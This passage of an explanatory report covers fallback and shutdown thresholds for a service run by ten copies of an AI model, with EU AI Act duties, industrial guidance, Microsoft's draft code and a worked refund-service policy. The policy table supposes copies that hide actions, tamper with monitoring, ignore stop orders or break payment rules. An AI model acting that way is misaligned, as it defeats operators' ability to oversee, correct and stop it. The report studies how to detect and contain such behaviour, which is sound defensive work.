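| Another supplier's model | Helps if it uses other servers | Helps in part, because errors overlap | Safer, with restricted access |
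| Software with fixed rules | Helps with routine tasks | Helps with routine tasks | Helps with routine tasks |
| AI proposes, staff approve | No help | Helps if staff can spot the errors | Risky, since the AI still chooses what staff see |
| Fewer services or longer waits | Helps | Helps | Helps |

An operator can combine several of these options. The shop might use the fixed rules for small refunds, have staff decide large ones, and tell other customers to expect a delay.

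### Whether anyone would use the switch

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj argues that the economic pressure against switching off an AI people depend on is so strong that they probably won't do it unless they have backups. Setting a threshold in advance doesn't remove that pressure, because when the count reaches it, managers will see a certain loss from switching and only a possible one from waiting.

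Maharaj proposes preparing the alternatives in advance. The proposals include a human backup that always works, areas of life and of the internet that are free of AI, a more diverse group of decision-makers, drills and quarantine procedures. Maharaj wants these at every scale, from individuals and communities to organisations, regions and countries, so that they can support one another. The talk is a brief outline and offers no evidence that organisations with backups use their switches more readily, but the reasoning is plausible, because switching is easier to order when it reduces output by 205 tasks an hour than when it reduces it by 686.

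Another reply is that false switches may do little harm if they are short. At a threshold of two misbehaving copies, the example service switches wrongly about 1.6 times a year. If staff can complete 300 tasks an hour and engineers need four hours to clear the model, about 2,500 of the year's 6.1 million tasks, or 0.04%, go undone. If engineers need a week, the share rises to 1.7%. The amount of work lost therefore depends mostly on how fast the operator can investigate, and money spent on good records and test tasks makes it easier to use the switch.

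The operator can also make the decision harder to avoid. It could let a shift supervisor switch to human-only control without asking anyone, but require the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the service's output before switching back. Drills would make the switch routine. They would disrupt the service least at night, when a full team can complete all the tasks by hand.

None of this fully answers the objection. Backups cost money every day but are rarely needed, so the same pressure that discourages people from using the switch also tempts them to cut the backups that make it usable.

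### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, American and allied guidance on industrial systems, and Microsoft's draft code all call for human control in some form. Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies a number of failures or an error rate at which people should take over, and press reports on Microsoft's draft don't mention one.

The Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or serve as safety parts in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard, override or reverse their output. They must also be able to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent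 people confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must declare how accurate their system is, and may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require a manual fallback or specify how much work one should be able to handle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

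The closest thing to a switching threshold is a duty in *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. Organisations that use high-risk systems must suspend use if they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, and must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The Act leaves organisations to decide what counts as a reason, which they could do by writing down a threshold in advance, such as two misbehaving copies in a day.

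These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from the Spanish supervisor AESIA noted in December that the European standard on human oversight was still under development.

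The industrial guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others wrote in December 2025 comes closer to the method described here. The agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and tell them to cover the AI's new kinds of failure, and ways to bypass or replace it, in their emergency plans. They advise operators to limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to negotiate with suppliers for the power to disable AI features. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

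The guidance gives figures in an invented example about predicting generator failures, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. These targets are for judging whether the AI is worth having, not for deciding when to turn it off. All of the guidance is voluntary.

Microsoft's draft code is addressed to the models. According to Reuters, it would require them never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Digital Trends adds that a model would have to fail a task if completing it meant breaking a rule. This would help an operator, because a copy that stops and reports failure is easier to count than one that breaks a rule to finish.

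Microsoft was not yet training models on its draft code of conduct when it published it. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned a six-week consultation and a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide models from 2027. Microsoft asked the public, among other things, how the code is affected when several agents are involved, as they are in a service with ten copies.

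### A threshold policy for a refund service

The online shop's refund service is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the shop can set its own rules. Ten copies of one model handle 700 requests an hour, 500 easy and 200 hard. Staff need 30 minutes to start and can then complete 500 easy or 150 hard requests an hour. Each wrong refund cancels the value of nine correct ones, mainly because customers rarely return money paid by mistake. Late refunds annoy customers but do little other harm. These figures are assumptions, and so are the rates at which copies misbehave, which come from the original calculation.

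In the fallback, staff work alongside the program that pays small refunds by fixed rules, which can handle 250 of the easy requests an hour. The requests left for staff are harder on average, so staff can complete about 245 an hour instead of 300. Together they complete 495 requests an hour and leave 205 undone. After four hours without the AI, the backlog is about 940 requests, compared with 1,750 with staff alone. With this fallback, a 5.9% chance of a shared flaw is enough to justify switching.

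| What happens | Response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| One or two copies stop | Repair them | Each repaired copy passes a test |
| Three or more copies stop | Call staff to work alongside the remaining copies | Nine copies work |
| A copy gets nine or more of its 170 daily test tasks wrong | Isolate it and recheck its refunds since its last good test | The copy passes a new test |
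| Three or more copies fail the test on one day | Move all work to the previous version if it passes the test, otherwise to the fallback | Engineers have found and fixed the cause |
| One copy breaks a payment rule | Cancel its keys, hold the other copies' payments and review their records for that day | The other nine are clear |
| Two copies break a payment rule within 24 hours | Cancel all keys and use the fallback | Engineers have fixed the cause, and the copies pass a trial in shadow mode |
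| One copy hides an action, tampers with monitoring or continues after a stop order | Cancel all keys at once and use the fallback, with no language model | Security staff have investigated, and someone outside the service agrees |
| Monitoring records stop arriving for ten minutes | Hold all payments by the copies | Records resume, and staff have checked the gap |

The shift supervisor can act alone in ordering any of these responses. The policy sets no minimum number of working copies, because a stopped copy does no harm and staff can work alongside however many remain.

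The daily test uses about seven of the 30 tasks an hour that each copy can spare. A sound copy fails the test 0.8% of the time, so three would fail on the same day by chance only about once in 50 years.

The hold after a first broken rule will be the most frequent interruption, occurring about 35 times a year. If the review takes an hour, 700 requests will build up, and nine copies will need three and a half hours to clear them. The shop could shorten the hold by letting the fixed-rule program keep paying small refunds.

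Switching at two broken rules is still the right choice for any prior chance of a flaw between 0.6% and 37%, so the shop doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance. The choice depends more on how often sound copies break a rule. If they do so on more than about 2% of days instead of 1%, the shop should wait for a third copy. The shop should therefore measure this rate before relying on the policy, and again after every change to the model or its instructions.
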